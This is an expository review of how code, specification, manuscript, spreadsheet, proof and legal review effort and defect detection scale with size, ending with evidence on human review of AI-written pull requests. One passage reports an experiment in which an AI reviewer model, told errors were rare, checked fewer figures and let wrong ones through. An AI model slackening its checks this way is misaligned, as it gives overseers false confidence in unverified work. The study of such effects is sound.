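Unlike code, a requirements specification or a medical paper cannot be run, so careful reading is often the only check it gets. Experimenters have often given reviewers texts containing known errors and counted how many the reviewers reported. This gives a detection rate without having to estimate how many errors there were. But these experiments rarely varied the length of the text, so they are better evidence of how much reviewers miss than of how the misses grow with length.

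### Requirements and design documents

Few teams are likely to keep to the recommended pace for documents, 0.2 to 1.8 pages an hour, because it is so slow. If three people each read all of a typical Lucent specification, they covered about ten pages an hour, or more if they spent some of their time in meetings.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta tested whether a better way of reading would help reviewers find faults. They ran the experiment with 48 graduate students, then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Each reviewer searched a specification alone, and teams then met to collect the faults. Some reviewers read however they liked, some used a checklist, and others followed a *scenario*, a set procedure for finding one class of fault. One reviewer might follow every data item through the document to check that its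 type and units stay the same, while another looks for missing functions.

Reviewers who used scenarios had the highest detection rate among both students and professionals, and those who used a checklist did no better than those who read freely. The rates were still low. Panko lists the student experiment among several in which people usually caught 40 percent of the defects or fewer.

Scenarios may help because they turn an open-ended search into a list of comparisons. A reviewer following one data item needs to check only the passages that mention it, perhaps four or five in a well-organised specification of any length. Without a scenario, the reviewer has to notice that, for example, page 7 and page 41 disagree.

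The meetings produced no net gain in either group, because teams found some new faults but forgot to report about as many that a member had found alone. In Fagan's planning table, the meeting takes up nearly half of the team's person-hours for preparation and meeting combined. A team that wants to find more defects in the same number of person-hours might therefore replace the meeting with another reader, although a meeting can also settle disagreements and teach new staff.

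Porter and Votta compared ways of reading, not document lengths, so their results don't show whether a 60-page specification takes twice as long to review as a 30-page one, or longer. Contradictions between distant pages are a reason to expect it to take more than twice as long, but the experiment didn't measure that effect.

### Manuscripts with planted errors

Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by sending them papers with errors added. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. The table covers all eight weaknesses from the first trial but only the major errors from the second.

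| | Errors planted | Average found per reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 2008 trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2008 trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| 2008 trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Stopping early can't explain most of the errors that reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading, so reviewers might have noticed more than they reported. But in the later trial, the reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Over 60 percent of the rejecting reviewers identified biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments, compared with under 40 percent of the others.

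The journals' attempts to improve detection had little effect. Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers did no better when they didn't know who wrote the paper or when they had to sign their reports. Schroter and colleagues found that a short training course had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reached a similar conclusion from ten studies with 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts.

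Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than authors' own mistakes, but reviewers also miss many problems in real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Haste could be part of the reason reviewers miss errors. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial took an average of 109 minutes per paper without training and 117 with it. Reviewing a 3,000-word paper in 109 minutes means reading about 1,650 words an hour, three times the fast end of the range recommended for inspecting documents. At the midpoint of that range, the review would take ten hours. Few unpaid reviewers have ten hours to spare, and no trial has shown that they would find most of the errors in that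 time.

Some errors in manuscripts are also delocalised. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a study with a fictitious manuscript in which 68 percent of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reader can find this error only by comparing two sections that may each look sound alone. However, this is only one error in one paper, and reviewers also missed many errors contained in a single paragraph.

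Journals usually ask more than one person to review a manuscript. If three reviewers each had a 29 percent chance of finding any given error, and the chances were independent, together they would find 64 percent of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error.

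These trials don't give a size exponent. Godlee and colleagues used a single paper, and in the other trial every reviewer got the same three papers, with similar results for each. A medical paper is also short compared with the artifacts in the code studies, so a detection rate of about 30 percent indicates how much reviewers miss even when they can read the whole text in one sitting.

### Spreadsheets

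A spreadsheet resembles both a document and a program. An inspector can check most formulas one at a time, but the formulas depend on one another, and an error in any of them can change the final result.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83 percent. The whole gain came from pooling the members' lists. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

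If the members had found errors independently, their combined lists would have included 95 percent of the errors (1 − 0.37³), not 83. The gap suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find. If each person had a 95 percent chance of finding each of four errors and a 30 percent chance of finding each of the other four, one person would find about 63 percent on average and three people about 83 percent, matching both of Panko's figures. The first few readers would find nearly all the easy errors, and each extra reader would then add less.

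Real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, had students inspect spreadsheets that other students had built from a written description of a company. The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent. They found 69 percent of the slips people made while typing a formula they had planned correctly, but only 48 percent of the errors in the plan. For example, an inspector has to compare the spreadsheet with the description to notice a missing cost item, because the omission leaves no faulty cell.

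Two programs that flag suspicious cells did far worse, with 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities. Other researchers got much better results from such tools on spreadsheets from real companies, where the tools and their maps of each spreadsheet's structure accounted for about four fifths of the errors found. Those researchers did not know how many errors everyone had missed. Aurigemma and Panko suspect there were many, because the inspectors averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet.

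Professional inspections take much longer. Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 person-hours. Audits at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam typically took 25 to 75 hours for a spreadsheet of moderate size, and reviews of environmental planning models for the US Army Corps of Engineers took a few hundred hours. These figures come without formula counts, so they can't show how time grows with size.

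The experiments don't show it either. Panko was surprised that no experiment had systematically varied the size of code modules, and Aurigemma and Panko write that nobody had formally studied how many formulas to inspect at once. The nearest evidence is from Barnard and Price (1994), who reported that code inspectors found 72 percent more errors when modules were smaller. As with the other field data on code, the smaller modules may have differed in other ways.

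Review time for a spreadsheet probably follows the number of root formulas, meaning formulas that are not copies, much more closely than the number of filled cells. If someone writes one formula and copies it down 5,000 rows, an inspector who has checked the original needs only to confirm that the copies match. Panko therefore counts errors per root formula, and puts the rate at 2 to 5 percent before testing.

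As with code, inspectors who catch the same share of errors at every size miss more errors in a larger spreadsheet. This matters more when all the formulas feed one total, because any remaining error can make the total wrong.

### Refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

Every error in a mathematical proof matters in this way, because a single false step can leave the theorem unproved. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they "became exhausted and quit". Most journals use one to three referees. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission.

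The proof of the Kepler conjecture had about 250 pages of text as well as computer code. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count over 50,000 lines of code in Hales's part and 137,000 in Ferguson's. A computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, needed fewer than 3,000. Much of the review of the Kepler proof took place in a three-year seminar at a university in Budapest.

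The journal's editors attributed the difficulty to the proof's "complicated proof tree" and its many inequalities, which had "little internal structure". The referees checked many specific claims and found each one essentially correct. They said they were 99 percent certain of the proof, but could not certify all of it.

The proof shows that any counterexample to the conjecture would have to match one of a finite list of patterns, and a computer then rules out the patterns one by one. Ruling out each pattern is a separate calculation, so someone could check a thousand of them in any order. But spot checks were not enough, because the theorem also requires that the list is complete, and this depends on a long chain of geometric reasoning.

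While rewriting the proof, Hales and his collaborators found an incomplete argument in that chain. The original proof claimed that certain complicated shapes could be ignored, but did not fully prove it. They completed the argument, and the theorem still held. A referee could have checked any number of individual patterns without finding this gap.

The difficulty had other causes too. Hales and Ferguson submitted a set of separate papers whose notation varied slightly, and one of the journal's editors wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have let the referees finish. Nobody published the hours the referees spent, so the case gives no exponent. However, twelve experts failed to finish checking a long argument in several years, and delays in finding free time would not explain that.

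### How the proof was finally settled

In 2003 Hales began a project to produce a *formal proof*, in which a computer checks every logical step back to the axioms of mathematics. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team rewrote the argument before formalizing it. They made its chapters as independent of one another as possible, broke long proofs into series of short lemmas (intermediate results), and stated every assumption explicitly.

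Someone working on one lemma then needed to know only the definitions and lemmas it relied on. Groups in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi could work in parallel, and Hales writes that a formal proof of any lemma advanced the project, no matter who produced it or how. The team had listed the related pairs, as described earlier for parts of a program, so nobody had to search for them.

The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The result is about half a million lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the hardest set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, have run all the checks.

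People still have to check that the formal statement, which is a few lines long, expresses the Kepler conjecture and that the definitions it uses mean what they should. They also have to trust the core of the checking program, a few hundred lines that other researchers have examined closely. Neither task grows with the length of the proof. Journal review of *Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), the published version of the team's article, still took just over two years from submission to acceptance.

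The 20 work-years that Hales's team spent include writing a new proof, building libraries of basic geometry and verifying the computer calculations, so they are not a fair measure of the effort needed to review the original. The team also formalised the rewritten proof, not the one the referees had read. It removed most of the reviewing by doing a lot of extra writing, which is worthwhile for a famous theorem but rarely for a 30-page specification.

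### Legal document review

Legal document review can involve far more pages than the Kepler proof, but it is much easier to plan. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that bear on the dispute. Lawyers go through the emails and files a company has collected and mark whether each one is relevant and whether it is privileged, which usually means it contains confidential legal advice and can be withheld.

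A common planning figure for legal document review is about 50 documents an hour per reviewer, although a one-line email takes seconds and a long contract may take half an hour. At that pace, 10,000 documents take 200 hours and 100,000 take 2,000, so effort grows in proportion to size (an exponent of 1). A team can double its speed by doubling its staff, because a new reviewer who has read the instructions can start on any document without knowing what the others have read.

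The real exponent could be slightly above or below 1. Two things lower it: briefing the reviewers takes about as long for a small case as for a large one, and large collections tend to contain more duplicates, which software can remove. Rework raises it. For example, reviewers may learn halfway through that "Project Heron" was the internal name of the disputed deal, and then have to go back to emails they had marked as irrelevant. A search for the name usually finds those emails quickly, so the extra work is small. These effects are inferred from how the work divides, not from measured hours at different sizes.

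Reviewers often disagree about what is relevant. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) studied a review of about 1.6 million documents by 225 lawyers, done for a request from the US Department of Justice. Two new teams re-reviewed a sample of 5,000 documents. They gave the same answer for 70 percent of the sample, but much of that agreement was on plainly irrelevant documents. Of the documents that at least one new team marked as relevant, both marked only 28 percent. By the same measure, each new team's overlap with the original lawyers was about 16 percent.

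Review can therefore be inaccurate even when effort grows linearly with the number of documents. Some of the disagreement between reviewers is about which documents count as relevant, and clearer instructions could reduce it, but some must come from tired reviewers missing relevant documents. There is no obvious reason for either problem to be worse in a collection of a million documents than in one of ten thousand, as long as reviewers spend the same time on each document and take the same breaks.

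### Independent items and single arguments

These cases differ most in how far the parts depend on one another, and dependence raises the cost of review in two ways.

A reviewer may need some parts of a document in order to check others. A referee can't judge step 57 of a proof without knowing what the earlier steps established, whereas a reviewer can judge each email in a batch without reading the one before it. As with the related parts of a program, this makes the time per step grow only if the reviewer can't tell which earlier steps matter. The referees of the original Kepler proof had to reconstruct many of the connections between steps themselves.

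The other is that one missed error may spoil the whole result. Suppose a reviewer judges each part correctly 99 percent of the time. Over 100 emails, the reviewer makes one wrong decision on average, and the other 99 are unaffected. Over a proof of 100 essential steps, the chance of judging every step correctly is only 37 percent (0.99^100). To be 99 percent sure of the whole proof, the reviewer has to be right about each step 99.99 percent of the time, or about 99.999 percent of the time if the proof has 1,000 steps.

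The formulas in a spreadsheet are mostly easy to check separately, but they feed into a shared total, so an error in one can make the total wrong. In a specification, the reverse is often true. A contradiction between two pages is hard to find, but it may affect only one feature of the finished system.

Review effort depends less on the type of file than on how its parts relate. A merger contract and an email collection can both be legal files, but in the contract a definition on page 3 can change what a promise on page 90 means, and a lawyer who read the pages separately at 50 an hour would miss it. A set of 500 unrelated one-line fixes to a program is more like the email collection than like a proof. If someone who had not seen the rest could check a part chosen at random, adding parts should add review time in proportion, and a team can divide the work however it likes. Otherwise, the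 author can often save reviewers the most time by writing down what each part relies on.

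## Whether falling detection means superlinear cost

If reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in a large artifact than in a small one, large artifacts seem to need more than proportionally more review time. That may be true, but falling detection alone doesn't prove it. People who argue this way rely on some or all of five premises:

- Detection falls as artifacts grow.
- Size itself causes the fall, not the shorter time that reviewers spend on each line.
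- More time cannot win the lost defects back.
- The number of escaped defects has to stay constant as size grows, not just their share.
- Someone has to read the whole artifact.

Either of two conditions can make review time grow faster than size. If size itself lowers detection, reviewers need more time per line in a larger artifact to find the same share of defects. If the number of escaped defects has to stay constant, they need more time per line even when detection depends only on time per line. If extra time can't find the missed defects, even unlimited hours may not be enough. If a reader can judge the whole from a sample, review time may hardly grow at all.

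### The exponential detection law

Testing these premises requires a rule that relates the time reviewers spend to the share of defects they find. The usual rule comes from search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy during and after the Second World War. Koopman's *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) sets out methods for applying probability to detection, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the rule for a search at sea.

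If a searcher sweeps strips of water whose total area equals the search area, and the strips never overlap, the searcher is certain to find a drifting object there. If the strips fall at random, some overlap and others leave gaps. When the path is divided into n short pieces, each covering 1/n of the area, each piece misses the object with probability 1 − 1/n. All of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or 37 percent, as n grows. A random search that sweeps a total area equal to the search area therefore finds the object 63 percent of the time. Sweeping C times the search area finds it with probability 1 − e^(−C), which is 86 percent for C = 2 and 95 percent for C = 3.

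To apply this to a review, let r be the speed at which one pass over the text finds 63 percent of the defects. A reviewer who spends t hours on S lines makes the equivalent of rt/S passes, so

share found = 1 − e^(−rt/S)

If r is 200 lines an hour, a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour finds 39 percent of the defects, and one who reads 100 lines an hour finds 86 percent.

The law assumes that all defects are equally easy to see and that the reviewer never tires. It also treats reading as a random sweep, which is pessimistic. The U.S. Coast Guard treats random search and a perfect sweep as the lower and upper limits on what an organised search should achieve. To find the object 79 percent of the time, a random search has to cover the area 1.56 times and a perfect sweep 0.79 times. In research on industrial inspection, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*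 replaces the random search in its authors' earlier models with a systematic one. Code reviewers mostly read in order, but they can read a faulty line without noticing the fault, so a second pass can still find defects.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the same law to work out how long a person should spend checking a draft written by AI. Its model covers one draft at a time and has no term for length. The formulas for S lines in the rest of this section go beyond Lijo's paper, and no experiment has tested them directly.

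### Keeping the share constant

To find a share p of the defects, the reviewer needs

t = (S/r) × ln(1/(1 − p))

For 75 percent detection, the logarithm is about 1.39. At r = 200, a 400-line change takes 2.8 hours and a 4,000-line change takes 28, so the size exponent is exactly 1. The exponent is also 1 for any other curve in which detection depends only on time per line, because reaching the same share then takes the same time per line.

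Suppose the reviewer has only 2.8 hours for either change, and both have 10 defects per thousand lines. The reviewer finds three of the four defects in the small change, or 75 percent, but only 13 percent of the 40 in the large one, or about five. Finding 75 percent of the defects in the large change would take only ten times the hours for ten times the lines.

Even perfect evidence that detection falls with size would not show that review cost is superlinear. The actual evidence is weaker, since most of it is about the density of defects found. Some fall in detection is still likely, because reviewers spend less time per line on large changes.

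### Does size itself lower detection?

To tell whether falling detection means superlinear cost, one has to compare large and small artifacts that were reviewed for the same time per line. Paulk made such a comparison and found no significant effect of size, but it covered only short classroom programs.

The jEdit experiment by Baum and colleagues allows a rough check on larger changes, because they published both review times and detection rates. In the 31-line change, participants read about 220 lines an hour and found 59 percent of the defects. The exponential law gives that result if r is about 195. The table shows what the law predicts with this value of r for the two large changes, which participants read much faster.

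| | Speed (lines an hour) | Share found, predicted | Share found, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-line change | 220 | 59% (fitted) | 59% |
| 233-line change | 520 | 31% | 35% |
| 490-line change | 1,230 | 15% | 35% |

Participants did at least as well on the large changes as their reading speed alone would predict. Faster reading is therefore enough to explain the fall in detection, and size doesn't seem to have made it worse. Participants may have beaten the prediction by so much on the 490-line change because it contained moved code.

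The check is crude, since the small change had only three defects, and the result is different for delocalised defects. Participants found 76 percent of these in the small change. Fitted to that figure, the law predicts that they would find 45 percent in the 233-line change and 22 percent in the 490-line change, but they found 21 percent and 35 percent. Size may have an effect of its own on delocalised defects, as one would expect if reviewers have to compare pairs of parts, but these data are too few and too inconsistent to show it.

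Lijo's experiment on AI reviewers shows that a fall in detection can come entirely from reduced effort. A small model drafted briefs with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. A second model checked the briefs with a tool that showed one line of a filing at a time. When told that 30 percent of the drafts had errors, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that only 3 percent did, it looked up about seven fewer figures on average, and 9 of 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Lijo tested only one reviewer model and notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

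### When more time stops helping

Under the exponential law, a reviewer with enough time can find any share of the defects short of all of them. People searching images often do worse. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) describes research on soldiers looking for military targets. The usual formula for that task multiplies the exponential curve by a maximum probability of detection, because soldiers often miss the target even with unlimited time. More clutter in the scene lowers that maximum and slows the search.

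Reviewers, too, would probably miss some defects however long they read. In Dunsmore's first experiment, all 47 students missed two of the defects, although they read slowly. They might have found both with another day, but it seems unlikely that all of them had just run out of time.

A limit on the share of defects a reviewer can find doesn't make review time superlinear if the limit is the same at every size. If a reviewer can never see one defect in ten, finding 75 percent of the defects takes longer than it would without the limit, but ten times the lines still take ten times as long. Finding 95 percent is impossible at any size.

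The ceiling matters more if a team accepts only one escaped defect. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer with this blind spot would miss an average of 0.4 of the four defects in the 400-line change and four of the 40 in the 4,000-line change. A second reader might bring that four down to one. If the second reader had an equally large but unrelated blind spot, the pair would miss an average of 0.4 of the 40. Panko's spreadsheet inspectors tended to miss the same errors, so real pairs would miss more.

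The choice of reader may also matter. *What probability distribution describes search?* reports an experiment in which 42 observers looked for targets in 69 images that simulated two generations of sensor. The best observers' detection ceilings were 76 percent higher than average with the older sensor and 36 percent higher with the newer. If code reviewers differ as much, a better reader could find defects that an average one would miss even with extra hours.

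### Keeping the number of escaped defects constant

With d defects per line, an artifact of S lines has dS defects, and dS × e^(−rt/S) of them escape. Holding the average number of escapes to L takes

t = (S/r) × ln(dS/L)

The S inside the logarithm makes review time grow faster than size. The reviewer has to find a larger share of the defects in a larger artifact, and each further increase in that share takes more time per line. The table uses 200 lines an hour, 10 defects per thousand lines and one permitted escape.

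| | 400 lines | 4,000 lines | 40,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Hours to find 75 percent | 2.8 | 28 | 277 |
| Hours to let only one escape | 2.8 | 74 | 1,198 |
| Size exponent for one escape, from the previous column | | 1.4 | 1.2 |

For the 400-line change, the two standards are the same, because finding three of the four defects leaves one. For the 4,000-line change, the stricter standard requires finding 39 of the 40 defects, which takes about 27 times as long as reviewing the small change.

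The exponent falls from 1.4 to 1.2 because the logarithm grows slowly, and it keeps falling towards 1 at larger sizes. If reviewers compared every pair of parts, the exponent would instead rise towards 2. Both kinds of growth are superlinear, but only pairwise comparison becomes impractical for very large artifacts. At 40,000 lines, allowing only one defect to escape takes 4.3 times as long as finding 75 percent of the defects, which is a large increase but not a prohibitive one.

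An average of one escape is still a loose standard, because if escapes occur at random, the chance that none occurs is only 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance that nothing escapes, L has to be about 0.05. The 400-line change then takes 8.8 hours and the 4,000-line change takes 134, so the exponent over this range is 1.2, compared with 1.4 under the looser standard. A stricter standard takes more time at every size, but the time grows more nearly in proportion to size because the logarithm is already large for the small change.

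### What an escaped defect costs

Whether a team should hold the number of escapes constant depends on the damage they do, and Lijo's model shows how to take that into account. In the model, a draft contains a defect with probability q. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it costs R minutes, while an escaped defect costs c minutes later. A person who wants to minimise total expected time should check for

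κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

and should not check at all if q is below q†. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped defect costs ten hours and q† is 0.85 percent. If one draft in five is defective, the person should check each for about 16 minutes. If one in fifty is, 4 minutes is enough. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the drafts go out with a defect, because the person saves time on the better drafts instead of catching more. Lijo concludes that a better AI model makes the work faster but not cleaner, until it is good enough to skip checking.

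The same reasoning works for an artifact of S lines if each escaped defect adds its own cost. The average time to find a given defect is S/r, and the expected number of defects is dS. Minimising review time plus the cost of repairs and escapes gives

t = (S/r) × ln(d × r × (c − R))

The logarithm no longer contains size, so review time is proportional to size. A reviewer should stop when another hour would no longer find enough defects to justify the time, and that point depends on how many defects remain per line, not on the total number of lines. With 10 defects per thousand lines and Lijo's costs, the 400-line change should get 6 hours of review and the 4,000-line change 60. Review misses about 5 percent of the defects in each, or 0.2 defects in the small change and 2 in the large one.

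Review time becomes superlinear if an escaped defect does more damage in a larger artifact. Suppose finding a defect later takes 2 hours longer than finding it in review for the 400-line change, and 20 hours longer for the 4,000-line change. The formula then gives 2.8 and 74 hours, which match the times for one escape in the table. A team that insists on the same number of escapes at every size is therefore acting as if the damage from each escape grew in proportion to size.

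That assumption is reasonable for a proof or a spreadsheet with a single total, but less so for a collection of emails or a release that bundles unrelated features. A misaligned button does the same harm in a program of any size, and a team that tried to ship no more of them in a program ten times as large would be spending effort on quality its users might not notice.

### How well the law fits real reviewers

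The law fits Russell's inspection data well. If the code has 76 errors per thousand lines and r is 100 lines an hour, the law predicts that inspectors will find 37, 15 and 9.5 errors per thousand lines at his three speeds. The actual figures were 37, 15 and 8. About 130 errors and an r of 50 fit equally well, and three data points are too few to tell which is right. An r of 200 fits worse, giving 37, 18 and 12, so the worked example may be too optimistic about industrial code.

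Paulk's data fit the law less well. Programmers who reviewed their C code at 200 lines an hour or slower caught 53 percent of the defects. If they averaged 200, r was about 150, and the law predicts that another hour per thousand lines would have raised detection by about 7 points. In Paulk's regressions, the gain was 2 to 4 points. The gap would be smaller if these programmers averaged a slower rate, but detection probably rises less steeply with extra time than the law predicts.

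One likely reason is that some defects are harder to see than others. Reviewers find the easy ones in the first hours, and most of the rest are hard. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk found something similar when testing programs automatically with random inputs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same period might require doubling it again. This result may not carry over to code review, because a bug that random inputs rarely trigger may be obvious to a reader.

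When some defects are harder to find than others, the review time needed to find a constant share of them still grows linearly with size, but the time needed to leave only a constant number grows faster than the formula with a single r predicts. Suppose that one pass at 540 lines an hour finds 63 percent of the easier half of the defects, but a pass at 108 lines an hour is needed to find 63 percent of the harder half. Finding three of the four defects in the 400-line change still takes 2.8 hours on average. Leaving only one of the 40 in the 4,000-line change takes 111 hours instead of 74, which raises the exponent from 1.4 to 1.6.

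Differences among reviewers have a similar effect. According to *What probability distribution describes search?*, the exponential law describes one trained person looking for a bright spot on a plain background, but the pooled results of people with different abilities follow a mixture of exponentials. Studies of code review usually pool results in this way.

Lijo also tried other detection curves, in which the chance of finding a defect in the next minute rises or falls as the search goes on. The logarithmic formula failed for both kinds, and the share of drafts that went out with a defect no longer stayed constant as the drafts improved. For every curve, though, people who overestimate a draft's quality still check it less and let more defects through.

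The AI reviewers gave the exponential law mixed support. When Lijo limited them to 0, 1, 3 or 9 lookups, they caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 percent of the planted errors. An exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but it predicts about 28, 62 and 95 percent for 1, 3 and 9 lookups, and each limit had only 25 defective drafts. Nine lookups were enough to check every figure in the brief, and the exponential law doesn't allow for a complete search. When the reviewers could choose how much to check, 96 percent of them looked up either nothing or everything, although the model predicts that effort should rise gradually with the error rate.

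In *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws*, Koopman (1979) later questioned whether the many laws in use were operationally meaningful, which requires stating the physical conditions they assume and how to measure their quantities. Nobody has measured r for code review under controlled conditions, so the hours in these examples are illustrations. The difference between a constant share and a constant number of escapes is more robust.

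### Reading only a sample

Every calculation so far assumes that the reviewer reads all S lines, but manufacturers often don't inspect everything they ship. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military tested bullets this way in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to use.

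The sample size needed to judge a lot hardly depends on the size of the lot. In an example from the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, 5 percent of the items are defective and the inspector accepts the lot only if a sample of 20 has no defects. The lot passes 35.5 percent of the time if it has 1,000 items and 35.8 percent if it is infinitely large. The book warns against the older habit of inspecting a fixed percentage. With a 10 percent sample, a lot with 4 percent defective items passes 81 percent of the time if it has 50 items, but less than 2 percent of the time if it has 1,000.

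The rule of three gives the approximate sample size needed. If n randomly chosen items are all free of defects, one can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/n of the whole is defective. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of the items are defective therefore takes about 300 clean ones. The exact number is 258 for a lot of 1,000 and 298 for a lot of 100,000, so the required sample grows roughly as lot size to the power 0.03. A law firm could use this to check a finished document review, and would need to read about as many emails from a million as from ten thousand.

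Sampling is less useful for most code, for several reasons:

- It judges quality without improving it. Code with 10 defects per thousand lines has three defects in a random sample of 300 lines on average. A perfect reviewer would reject it 95 percent of the time, and someone would still have to find and fix the rest.
- Reviewers miss defects in the sample too. If they catch only half, 300 clean items show that fewer than 2 percent are defective, not 1 percent.
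- A sample can separate the two halves of a delocalised defect. A reviewer whose sample included `settings.py` but not `worker.py` would not see why the new retry delay was wrong.

Sampling also fails when a single rare defect would be disastrous. Suppose one function in 10,000 deletes customer records by mistake. A random sample of 300 functions includes it 3 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of including it, the reviewer must read 9,500 functions, so review time is again proportional to size. Review time also grows this way whenever a team permits only a fixed number of escaped defects, because a sample of 300 with no defects can't show that the defect rate is as low as one in 10,000.

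Someone who checks many similar artifacts can sample whole artifacts instead of pieces of one. Lijo uses the rule of three to decide when a person can stop checking an AI model's drafts. In the example where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.85 percent, a person would need to see 352 drafts in a row without a defect, all on the same kind of task, before it was safe to stop. In Lijo's experiment, the small model wrote 140 briefs without making an error of its own, so its error rate was below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Checking was only worthwhile above 4.5 percent, so the reviewers could have skipped those drafts. The calculation holds only if future drafts resemble past ones, so a clean record on one-page briefs is weak evidence about forty-page reports.

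### Tests and formal proofs

Automated tests reduce the number of defects before review. Suppose tests catch 80 percent of the defects, lowering the density from 10 to 2 per thousand lines. The 4,000-line change now has eight defects, and leaving only one takes 42 hours of review instead of 74. Review time falls by less than half because it depends on the logarithm of the density. A 400-line change has 0.8 defects on average after testing, so it meets the standard of at most one remaining defect without any review.

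Real savings could be smaller, because the defects that tests miss may also be harder for people to see. Someone also has to check the tests. If the author wrongly believes that `time.sleep` takes its argument in milliseconds, a test that replaces the real function with a stand-in based on the same belief will pass. On the other hand, a team can rerun the same tests on every later change with almost no effort, while a reviewer's reading helps mainly with the current change.

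With a formal proof, people don't need to read the proved part at all. As with the Kepler conjecture, they read only the statement, the definitions and the core of the checking program, however long the proof is.

Software specifications are rarely as short as the statement of the Kepler conjecture. If a program's specification grows in proportion to its features, the time to review it probably grows at least linearly, though from a much lower starting point. Reviewers of a 4,000-line program with a 200-line specification have a twentieth as much to read, although each line of the specification may take longer to check than a line of code. The team also has to write the proof, which can take far more work than the review it replaces. The proof covers only the properties in the specification, so a program proven to wait for `RETRY_DELAY` seconds will still wait more than eight hours if someone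 has set the value to 30,000.

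## Review of code written by AI agents

Tests and formal proofs let a team read less code and still trust it. But many teams now read less because AI agents write more code than people have time to check. A coding agent is a program built on a language model. It edits files, runs commands and can open pull requests, and one developer can run several at once.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

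The most detailed evidence comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's tool logs and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

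Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. After the announcement, the median AI-labelled pull request had 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others.

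Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company closed the gap.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

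People did more reviewing in total. If the shares in the table apply to the same period as the 3.1-fold growth, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39). But the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company's data don't record how carefully reviewers read the code before approving it silently, or whether they read it at all.

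AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, with size held constant. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The merge times are calendar time, so they include waiting. We can't tell from this comparison how review time grows with size, because the model compares changes of the same length.

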